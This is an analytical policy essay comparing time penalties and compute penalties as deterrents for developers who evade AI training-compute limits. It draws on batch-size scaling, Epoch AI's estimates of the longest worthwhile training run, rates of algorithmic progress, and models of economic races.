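# Delay or extra compute: which penalty deters an AI developer who evades limits on training

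## How a training run trades chips against months

Rules that limit the computation used to train AI models may cap the size of a single run, forbid large runs for some years, or require developers to declare their runs and admit inspectors. An evading developer, one who breaks the rules and tries to hide it, usually has to train less efficiently than one who works in the open. The result can be a time penalty, which is the extra calendar time before the model is ready. It can also be a compute penalty, which is the factor by which evasion multiplies the chip-months needed to train a model of the same quality. A chip-month is one AI chip in use for one month. People who write the rules can influence which penalty an evader faces, so they need to know which deters more. The two are hard to compare because a developer can often convert one into the other.

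### What the chips do

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in steps until the model predicts its training data well. Each step uses a batch of examples, which for a language model is perhaps millions of tokens (the word fragments in which it reads text). The chips compute how far off the model's predictions are and which way to shift each parameter to reduce the error. They then apply these shifts, together called the gradient, and the next step starts from the updated parameters. Wall-clock time is the calendar time from the start of the run to its end.

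Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, according to *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to how it measures AI models. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations (our calculation). No single chip can do that in a useful time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. One A100 would have needed about 6,500 years to do the same work (our calculation).

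Seen from the hardware side, the same total is a product of four factors:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. It never comes near 100% because chips wait for data from their own memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs, though some recent developers report less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running and 18% when the slow warm-up after restarts is included. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller run, records about 235,000 chip-hours of pre-training on up to 512 A100s over roughly 23 days, at 21% of each chip's peak of 312 trillion operations per second. Multiplying chip-time by peak speed and utilisation gives a total of about 5.5 × 10²² operations (our calculation).

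Epoch AI found that between 2018 and its latest data, the number of chips in the largest training runs grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold, while utilisation hardly changed. Training time has the least room left to grow, since Epoch AI estimates that a developer planning a run longer than about nine months would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms.

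### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A training run on 10,000 chips for three months uses 30,000 chip-months. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, which peak at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation is 40%, the run performs roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations (our calculation), somewhat more than training GPT-4 took.

Suppose first that the developer may use only 5,000 chips at a time. The run lasts six months and still uses 30,000 chip-months. A cap on the size of a computing cluster imposes this pure delay on any developer who obeys it.

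If instead all 10,000 chips stay at work but each does half as much useful training per day, the run needs 60,000 chip-months. Slow links between chips or frequent interruptions can cause this. The number of operations doesn't change, so a threshold in FLOP would treat this run and the original as the same size, although this one uses twice as many chip-months.

A less efficient training method can increase chip-months as much as slow chips do. If the model needs twice as many operations to reach the same quality and utilisation stays the same, the FLOP count and chip-months both double. The term "compute penalty" covers both cases because both require more chip-months.

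Buying more chips to keep the original finish date is a response to a penalty and should be counted separately from the penalty itself. The extra chips leave the total at 60,000 chip-months and return the finish date to month three.

| Change to the run | Chips | Months | Chip-months | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 1× |
| Half the chips | 5,000 | 6 | 30,000 | 1× |
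| Half the throughput per chip | 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 1× |
| Twice the operations for the same quality | 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 2× |
| Either doubling, with chips added to keep the date | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 1× or 2× |

(All figures in the table are our calculations from the identity.)

A compute penalty thus fixes only the product of chips and months, which must equal the penalty times the original chip-months. If the original run used 10,000 chips for three months, a twofold penalty lets the developer use, for example, 20,000 chips for three months with no delay, 15,000 for four months with a one-month delay, or 10,000 for six months with a three-month delay. For a developer who rents, the bill is the same in each case. At the €2 per chip-hour that *EngGPT2* assumes for its A100s, the extra 30,000 chip-months come to about €44 million (our calculation). A developer who can rent the chips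 and cares at all about the finish date will therefore use more chips rather than accept a delay.

The developer loses that freedom in two situations. The first is a shortage of chips. If the developer cannot get more, because nobody will sell them or because a large order would attract attention, a twofold penalty doubles the length of the run. How soon this happens depends on scale. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, by the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and its owner could easily find another 10,000. But a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips, according to an estimate that Transformer reports. OpenAI had about 500,000 in all when that estimate was made, and a twofold penalty would have raised the need to at least 400,000 (our calculation).

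The choice also disappears when chips are plentiful but more of them no longer shorten the run.

### Why extra chips save less and less time

Developers spread a training run across chips mostly by dividing up each batch. Each chip processes its portion, and the chips then combine their results into one gradient. With more chips, the developer can use larger batches and so needs fewer steps. But the gradient is an average over the examples in the batch, and once that average is accurate, further examples barely improve it. Doubling the batch then doubles the work per step but saves few steps. However many chips the developer has, the steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. The layers of the model also have to run in order within each step.

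The exchange rate between time and compute goes back to McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, who derived it from a simple model of noisy gradients and tested it on eight tasks, from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2. Their result amounts to two formulas:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

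The number of steps determines how long a training run takes, and the number of examples determines how much compute it uses. At the critical batch size, both are twice their minimum. Well below that size, a larger batch saves a lot of time for little extra compute. Going from a tenth of the critical size to a fifth removes 45% of the steps and adds 9% to the computation. Doubling the batch from the critical size removes 25% of the steps and adds 50% to the computation (our calculations). Larger batches can never reduce the number of steps below its minimum.

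In the 10,000-chip example, the answer of 20,000 chips for three months assumes that twice the chips do twice the work. Suppose the original run is already at the critical batch size, evasion doubles the duration of every step, and the developer can use more chips only by enlarging the batch. The run then takes 4.5 months on 20,000 chips and 3.75 months on 40,000, and no finite number of chips brings it back to three months (our calculation). These figures are at the pessimistic end of the range, because in practice a developer can also split the existing batch more finely or divide the model itself among more chips.

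It is less certain how close real runs are to the critical batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it directly by branching short runs off saved stages of two open language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The critical size began near zero, climbed quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. For these models, the indirect measure proposed in the 2018 work, based on noise in the gradient, was several orders of magnitude too low. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew, the team retrained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result. Larger runs can probably use even larger batches, since *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites findings that the critical size rises with compute, mainly because larger runs train on more data. The shape of the 2018 curve is still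 a useful guide, but the curve bends at a larger batch size than the gradient noise suggests.

Both of those alternatives, which leave the batch size alone, also have diminishing returns. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, simulated a cluster of H100s and found that splitting the same batch over eight times as many chips trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only 2.7 times faster, which triples the chip-months. For a 70-billion-parameter model, dividing the model itself eight times more finely gave a 3.75-fold speed-up, and dividing it further gave no additional speed-up. Min also describes a run that extra money could not speed up. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a fixed stock of 10 trillion tokens, with the batch size that gives the best result, would occupy about 6,100 H100s for 22.6 years. Min calls that figure an extreme extrapolation from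 models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but it does show how a run can need relatively few chips and still take impractically long. A developer on a deadline would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model.

Latency, the minimum delay before a chip finishes even a tiny operation or a message reaches the next chip, also sets a hard floor on how long a training run takes. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates this floor by allowing nine millionths of a second for each matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a layer. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs at least 400 of these in sequence per step, and a long run has millions of steps. The paper concludes that, for a three-month run, utilisation starts to fall beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, where moving data becomes the bottleneck, and that a run much above 10³¹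 is impossible on any number of chips. Between those points, extra chips still help, but at a falling rate. At the latency limit, doubling the cluster halves its utilisation and does not make the run finish any sooner.

The example run is planned to take three months, far above this floor, which under the same assumptions is about two and a half hours for 3 × 10²⁵ operations (our calculation). The estimate of the limit is also rough, because the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed batches of 4 million tokens; the 17 million that Merrill and colleagues measured would make the largest possible run about eighteen times larger (our calculation), if it carried over to much larger models. In an ordinary data centre, a developer that can pay for more chips and find a supplier can therefore make up much of the lost time by adding chips.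 However, the floor rises in proportion to the delay on each message, and restrictions on the links between chips can bring it, or the related limit on bandwidth, much closer.

### Who evades which rule

Who is likely to evade a rule depends on the rule. A threshold in FLOP, above which a developer must report a run or obtain permission, applies mainly to companies, and to more of them each year. Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027. A company might describe such a run falsely, or leave it out of its declarations while using a data centre that the authorities know about. Under an international treaty or a pause, the evader may be a state, which could build a data centre in secret or gather a large, scattered stock of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses these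 possibilities by having a verifier, the body that checks compliance, confirm that declared uses are what the developer claims, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that no hidden stock of chips exists. The paper limits this task to cases where thousands of chips are used for several months, which includes the 10,000-chip example. A company that cheats usually wants customers or a lead over its rivals, while a state may fear that its own restraint will leave it weaker than an adversary who cheats.

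Developers that evade the limits differ in how much they value a month or a chip. A company with a close rival may gladly double its hardware to avoid a three-month delay. A state with few chips cannot make that trade, and one with no close rival may not mind the delay. Which penalty hurts an evading developer more, extra chips or extra months, and what would reverse the answer?

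## Epoch AI's estimate of the longest run worth doing

Extra months hurt a developer even without a rival, because chips and training methods improve while the run is under way. Epoch AI's estimate of about nine months for the longest run worth doing updates a calculation in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). The calculation also gives a first idea of how much a time penalty hurts a developer.

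### Where the limit comes from

Imagine a developer with a fixed sum of money and a fixed deadline, who spends the whole sum on chips on the day the run starts and then trains until the deadline. The only choice left is the start date. An early start gives the chips longer to work, but a late start buys better chips, because the computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at some yearly rate g. Chips bought L years before the deadline are slower per dollar than chips bought on the last day, by a factor of e^(−gL). They then work for L years, so the total is

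compute by the deadline = constant × L × e^(−gL)

The slope of this curve is proportional to 1 − gL, which is positive when L is below 1/g and negative when L is above it, so the total peaks at a run length of 1/g. Delaying the start slightly reduces the developer's working time by a fraction 1/L per year of delay and improves its chips by a fraction g per year, and these effects cancel when L = 1/g.

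Sevilla and colleagues started with hardware. Performance per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.281 and the best run about 3.55 years long. We calculated the output of runs of different lengths, using as the unit the work that chips available on deadline day would do in one year. A one-year run yields 0.76, a 3.55-year run 1.31 and a six-year run 1.11.

The best run length, 1/g, doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on any constant loss of efficiency. If evasion makes every chip work at half speed, the developer gets half as much compute by the deadline, but its best run length stays the same.

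### What improves while the developer waits

Algorithms improve over time, as chips do, so a developer can reach the same quality with fewer operations. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms so that runs from different years can be compared. Budgets grow too, so a developer who waits may have more to spend. When several of these factors grow exponentially, their growth rates add up, and the sum replaces g.

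| What improves | Can the developer add chips during the run? | g per year | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | No | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | Yes | no single rate | 10.2 months |

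The results range from half a year to three and a half years because the factors grow at different speeds. In the 2022 data, hardware improved about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 1.7-fold, while budgets grew 2.8-fold. A developer who must buy all its chips at the start therefore has a strong reason to wait for next year's larger budget.

That reason no longer applies if the developer can add chips while training. It can then start with the money it has and spend the rest as it comes in, so starting early loses none of the later budget. The only remaining disadvantage of starting early is that the first chips are older, and the best run length goes back to 3.6 years.

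A developer can save a half-trained model and continue on newer machines, but it may have to keep the training method it started with. In the last case in the table, which Epoch AI added in May 2026, the budget also nearly triples each year. Much of the computing then happens late in the run, using the old method, so the limit is shorter than in the case with hardware and algorithms alone.

Two other factors shorten these limits, though Sevilla and colleagues did not quantify them. Progress is uneven, and a developer who can't predict it has reason not to commit money to a long run. Large runs also break down, and errors sometimes force developers to discard unfinished work.

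### The 2025 update

Epoch AI recalculated the longest worthwhile training run in 2025 with newer growth rates. It estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold, and that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year. These rates give a limit of 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months, down from 14 to 15 months in the 2022 report. Nearly all of the decrease comes from the faster improvement in algorithms.

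The update leaves out growing budgets, on the grounds that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. The case added in 2026 makes that omission harder to defend, because growing budgets shorten the best run even when developers can add chips, as long as the training method is fixed at the start. Budgets have kept growing, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. We calculate that the limit with added chips is about six months if, each year, algorithms improve threefold, chips per dollar rise 1.49-fold and training budgets grow 3.5-fold. The last two rates are Epoch AI's November 2026 figures for chip value and training costs.

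### The cost of running too long

The same curve shows what a developer loses by missing the best length. Setting L to k times 1/g and dividing by the value at the peak gives

share of the best result = k × e^(1−k)

The result here is effective compute at the deadline. We can also express the loss in time, because a developer with the same money and a run of the best length would have matched the overlong run (k − 1 − ln k)/g years earlier. The table gives our results from both formulas for the 8.6-month limit.

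| Run length | Multiple of the best length | Share of the best result | Months behind the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | 0.5 | 82% | 1.7 |
| 8.6 months | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 12.9 months | 1.5 | 91% | 0.8 |
| 17.2 months | 2 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 25.8 months | 3 | 41% | 7.8 |

The curve is almost flat near its peak. A developer whose run is 50% longer than the best length ends up less than a month behind. At three times the best length, it ends up nearly eight months behind, and the loss keeps growing with longer runs. A time penalty that extends a run from eight months to twelve therefore does little to make the model obsolete by the time it is finished, though finishing late may itself harm the developer.

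A developer facing a severe slowdown can also wait before training. Suppose evasion makes a three-month run ten times slower and the developer can't spend more than its original budget on chips. If it starts at once, it finishes in 30 months. If it can use the chips and algorithms that the rest of the world keeps improving, it can finish in a little over 19 months by waiting almost 11 months, buying chips then, and training for 8.6 months (our calculation). With a twofold slowdown, the run takes six months, which is less than the longest run worth doing, so the developer should start at once and finish three months late. Waiting helps less under a treaty that slows progress everywhere.

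So a slowdown delays an evader by less than the slowdown factor suggests, at least while outside progress continues. The calculation assumes the developer knows about the slowdown in advance. A developer that discovers it halfway through the run has already bought its chips and chosen its method.

### How long frontier runs last in 2026

Epoch AI also forecast when frontier runs would reach its 2025 limit. It had known or estimated training times for 38 of the language models released since 2020 that ranked in the top five by compute at their release. Those times had grown about 1.4-fold a year (1.3 to 1.5). At that pace, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

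The forecast implies that frontier runs in November 2026 should take about seven months (our calculation). They appear to take about half that. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a short comment on OpenAI's recent progress, gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for the largest runs. This is weak evidence, since it summarises other people's guesses and the leading laboratories publish little about their runs. But it fits the few public cases, such as GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, which each took about three months. If run lengths had grown 1.4-fold a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have more than tripled by now (our calculation).

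If the largest runs take three to four months today and get 1.4 times longer each year, we calculate that they will reach 8.6 months between early 2029 and early 2030, at the late end of Epoch AI's interval or just after it. A related Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed a limit of one year and estimated that runs would reach it in March 2029, which now also looks early.

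A developer whose honest run would take three and a half months can train at half speed and still finish within the 8.6-month limit. Once honest runs take eight or nine months, any slowdown puts the evader over the limit. Longer runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. According to the same analysis, training compute grew 4.8-fold a year, but it would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted exactly a year. When runs stop lengthening, developers will need more chips to keep training compute growing as fast, and an evader who needs twice as many will have a harder time finding them.

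### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

In the model, if the longest run worth doing is 8.6 months, a three- or four-month run gets a developer only 67% to 79% of the effective compute it could have had by the same deadline (our calculation). Either developers care about something the model leaves out, or the true limit is lower than 8.6 months.

In 2023, a student working with Epoch AI researchers in a mentorship programme looked for the first kind of error. The student combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 training runs, of which 95 had enough information to use. The longest of these lasted six months, which exceeded the tightest limit (5.4 months at the growth rates of the time) but was within all the others.

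The data gave less support to the reasoning behind the limits. If developers traded run length against better hardware, those who planned shorter runs in a given year should have had more cost-effective chips. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had four runs. The average run used a chip model that was two and a half years old and about half as cost-effective as the best on sale. Longer runs also got far more compute per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training longer. That correlation is partly built in, because compute per dollar is calculated from the length of the run, but the age of the chips is hard to dismiss. The results were the same for runs above 100 hours and for runs above 10²⁰ operations.

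Members of EleutherAI, an open group of AI researchers, told the student that they didn't plan around new hardware because it comes in large jumps that are hard to predict. New chip generations also arrive only every one to two years, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually means using the same chips. The student concluded with more than 95% confidence that the model did not describe how developers had chosen their run lengths, though its limits remained plausible.

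Sevilla has since replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper bound of roughly a year, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. In practice, he wrote, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. This is compatible with the data. A developer who also wants to finish early will choose a shorter run than one who only wants the most compute by a deadline, so runs can stay under the limit even if nobody calculates it.

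The original report defended its fixed deadline in a similar way. It argued that the most compute-intensive model in any given quarter should come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length, and that laboratories far from that length will fall behind whether or not they plan by the formula. The short runs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this defence, because the leading laboratories are the ones training for less than half of the supposed best length.

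*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives Sevilla's explanation some support. In it, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a six-week delay to pretraining as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer who sees six weeks that way won't add five months to a run to get a quarter more effective compute. The 1/g limit greatly understates how much a time penalty would hurt such a developer, because the harm begins in the first week of delay rather than in month nine.

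### Rented and reused chips

The derivation also assumes that a developer buys chips for one run, which few large developers do. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their research computing on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Developers use the chips for other work before and after the final run, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes much less money than the formula assumes.

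Renting favors even shorter runs. A renter pays the same for a given number of chip-months whether it uses a few chips for a long time or many chips briefly, and it gains nothing by starting early. Sevilla and colleagues therefore expect it to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. They consider this realistic only when the run needs a small part of the available rental capacity. Diminishing returns to extra chips also limit how much a renter can shorten a run.

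Owned chips do more work when a run lasts longer, and near the best length that gain almost cancels the loss from using older methods, so a slightly longer run makes little difference to an owner. A renter who has to spread the same chip-months over a longer period gets no more work for the money and still has to use the older methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each month added to the renter's run, including the first, reduces effective compute at a fixed deadline by about 9% (our calculation). Time penalties are therefore harder on an evader who rents chips than on one who owns them, as long as the rule prevents the renter from fitting the same chip-months into a shorter run.

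### How fast algorithms improve

The limit depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, the least certain number in the calculation. The 2022 report relied on a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain over seven years. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* replaced that figure with the threefold yearly gain, based on an analysis of 231 language models. After a later update of the data, the 95% interval for that gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

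In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho explains why the range is so wide. Researchers collect the compute, test scores and release dates of past models, and work out how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Companies often keep the compute secret and the tests soon become too easy, so the estimates depend on few data points. One such calculation gave a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but have usually assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods, which is plainly untrue. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

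*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, makes the sceptical case. It estimates that better core algorithms have brought a total gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer design that nearly all language models use. Better data and new kinds of training add to that. The post also argues that Amodei's estimate of about fourfold a year probably counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, its utilisation tends to fall, and its engineers then work to restore it. Amodei may count the recovery as algorithmic progress, although an outside observer has already counted the extra chips as extra compute.

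Part of the disagreement concerns gains that grow with the size of the run. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations and combined with a few smaller improvements, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, but 10²³ is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of the team, describes the same pattern across algorithms from 2012 to 2023.

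A developer who already uses the Transformer increases its advantage by training a larger model, not by waiting. An estimate that compares small old models with large new ones will count that increase as yearly progress, so the resulting limit on run length will be too short.

The limit should also exclude any improvement that a developer can add during or after the run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and for 18 months its gains came from later stages of training. A developer with an old base model could adopt all of those later improvements. Ho's tenfold guess includes such gains, so it is probably too high for this purpose.

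A rate of 30% a year, on the other hand, now looks too low. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its method matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the operations. Magic compared how well the models predict text they had not seen, and found a 48-fold advantage on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics problems. Better data may account for some of this, and Magic doesn't say how many years the gains took. But growth of 30% a year would mean less than a tenfold gain since 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of that size between two current methods.

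Our calculations in the next table show how much depends on the answer. They use the November 2026 hardware figure of 1.49-fold a year and leave out budgets.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Longest run worth doing | Share of the best result that a 12-month run keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 18 months | 93% |
| 2× | 11 months | nearly 100% |
| 3× | 8 months | 91% |
| 10× | 4.4 months | 49% |
| 50× | 2.8 months | 16% |

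If growth is threefold a year or less, an evader can stretch its run to twelve months and lose at most a tenth of what it could have had, but it loses half if growth is tenfold. Tenfold growth would also explain the short runs of 2026 even without competition, since three to four months would then be close to the best length.

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that the rate has changed. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster. The figures reflect both better algorithms and more compute, so they don't give a new value of g. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure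 of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a researcher at METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, credits much of the recent acceleration in AI research to compute efficiency. gw thinks it more likely that OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

If gw is right, the yearly rate will fall back, and the formula's smooth exponential is a poor guide to any single run. OpenAI's base models of early 2023 and late 2025 scored similarly, so a developer with the same opportunities who began a two-year run in 2023 would have missed little progress in pretraining. The developer would have missed the largest improvement in the series by beginning a one-year run in late 2025 instead.

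## Leading laboratories in an open race: what a month of delay costs

A frontier laboratory's model is worth less once rivals have released theirs. The more value a laboratory would lose this way, the more willing it is to pay for extra chips to avoid extra months of delay.

### Why firms pay for speed

Economists usually assume that a research project costs more the faster it must finish, and that each further week saved costs more than the one before. The batch-size formulas of 2018 imply the same for training runs. A developer already at the critical batch size needs 12.5% more computation to finish 10% sooner, and three times as much computation to finish 40% sooner. If the run takes three months and costs $200 million, saving nine days costs an extra $25 million and saving 36 days costs an extra $400 million (our calculations).

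Firms pay such prices when most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the theory to Glenn Loury's 1979 model and two 1980 models, one by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde and the other by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz. In Loury's model, each firm decides once how much to spend. Spending more raises its chance of making the discovery in any given month, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

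Whether more rivals make a firm hurry can depend on when it pays for its research. In Loury's model, firms pay everything at the start, and each spends less when there are more rivals because it is more likely to lose the money. Lee and Wilde assume instead that firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins, and they find that each firm spends more when there are more rivals. A laboratory that rents its chips, or can move them to other work after losing, is closer to Lee and Wilde's case.

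Dasgupta and Stiglitz also considered a race without luck, in which the firm that spends slightly more always wins. Even a short delay can then lose a firm the whole prize. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1982 model, firms plan how their spending will change over time, and losers can imitate the winner, which makes finishing first worth less.

AI laboratories share their market, so none of these winner-take-all models fits them exactly. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. They assume that a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress less valuable in percentage terms. If so, a month of delay matters at least as much to a laboratory with a close rival as to one far ahead. In other models in this literature, firms that fall far behind give up, so a time penalty that makes second place certain might stop a project.

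### A price for each penalty

Suppose an honest run costs K and evasion multiplies the compute it needs by m. Suppose also that a model released on time would earn V before training costs, and that each month of delay removes a fraction of about δ from the value that remains. Then

cost of a compute penalty = (m − 1) × K

cost of a delay of D months = V × (1 − e^(−δD))

In Loury's race, δ is the rivals' combined chance of finishing in any month, so e^(−δD) is the probability that the prize is still available after D months.

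Suppose a model is worth $2 billion and its training run costs $200 million, both invented figures. Doubling the compute costs another $200 million. A three-month delay costs about $427 million if δ is 8% a month, but about $59 million if δ is 1%. The laboratory would rather double its compute in the first case and wait in the second. The next table shows our results for other delays, using the same figures.

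| Monthly loss δ | One month late | Three months late | Six months late | Delay that costs as much as doubling the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20m | $59m | $116m | 10.5 months |
| 3.5% | $69m | $199m | $379m | 3 months |
| 8% | $154m | $427m | $762m | 1.3 months |
| 15% | $279m | $725m | $1,187m | 3 weeks |

A three-month delay costs the developer more than doubling the compute if each month takes more than about 3.5% off the model's value. That threshold depends on the cost of the run relative to the value of the model. If the run cost $1 billion and the model were still worth $2 billion, doubling the compute would cost $1 billion, much more than a three-month delay at 8% a month.

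By the same formula, at 8% a month a laboratory would use up to 3.1 times the original compute to avoid finishing three months late, but at 1% it would use at most 1.3 times (our calculations). A laboratory that can avoid the three-month delay by buying extra chips for less than $427 million will do so, and the rule then costs it only the price of the chips. A time penalty therefore has its full effect on a rich laboratory only when extra chips can't shorten the run.

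### How fast a leading model loses value

No laboratory publishes its δ, but release dates give a rough idea of how long a top model stays ahead. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September 2026 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). By 28 September it had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but held it back. Google made its new top model generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). These dates fit Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

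A model keeps some of its value after it loses the lead, because many customers stay with it if it still does their work or if switching is a nuisance. A three-month lead therefore doesn't mean that a model loses a third of its value each month. If a quarter of a model's value depends on being ahead and leads last three months on average, the first month of delay costs about 7% of the total value, close to the 8% case. Once the lead is gone, further delay costs little. A six-month delay costs $432 million on these assumptions, compared with $762 million in the table (our calculations). The simple formula therefore probably overstates the cost of long delays for laboratories with loyal customers.

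Revenue growth seems at first to imply a larger loss from delay. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had so far grown at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. If better models cause all of the 2026 growth, a laboratory that falls a month behind its own schedule and never catches up will earn 16% less at every later date, which corresponds to a δ of about 17% in the formula. Todd's figures for single companies give a δ of about 10% for OpenAI, whose revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year, and 19% for Anthropic, whose revenue has grown tenfold a year.

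At the same growth rate, a delay costs much less if it affects only one model. Suppose a model sells for a year before its successor replaces it on a fixed date, and its sales grow as fast as the whole market. The first three months then bring in only about 10% of its revenue. Missing them costs $195 million of the invented $2 billion, nearly the same as doubling the compute. If the model sells for only six months, the first three bring in 37%, or $746 million (our calculations). A shorter product life makes each month of delay much more expensive, and product lives are getting shorter in late 2026. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, although they differ in speed and depth and did not simply replace one another.

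The short training runs of 2026 are another clue to δ. A laboratory that stops after three and a half months must think that the improvement from another month of training is worth less than the month and the use of the chips. We assume that a model's value grows as a fixed power of its compute. With the invented figures, stopping then makes sense at δ = 8% if ten times the compute would make the model about 2.4 times as valuable, but at δ = 1% only if it would make the model about 1.36 times as valuable. In the second case, spending $1.8 billion more on a run would add only about $0.7 billion of value, and laboratories would have little reason to keep increasing their training budgets as they do. The higher δ fits their behaviour better, though fear of breakdowns or of being stuck with an old training method would also keep runs short.

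Compute has also become more expensive for the leading laboratories. Siddiqui reports that in September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers' use of Astra was straining its capacity. When a company is turning customers away, each chip it adds to a training run costs it the revenue that the chip could have earned from them. K in the formula should include that revenue as well as the rent or purchase price. This makes a compute penalty heavier, and in a severe shortage the laboratory can't add chips at all and has to accept a delay instead.

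This evidence suggests that δ for a frontier laboratory is roughly 3% to 20% a month. Most of that range is above 3.5%, the rate at which a three-month delay costs as much as doubling the compute, but the range depends on invented values for the model and the run.

### Whether progress has sped up

If rivals improve faster, a late model faces stronger competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that this is happening. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

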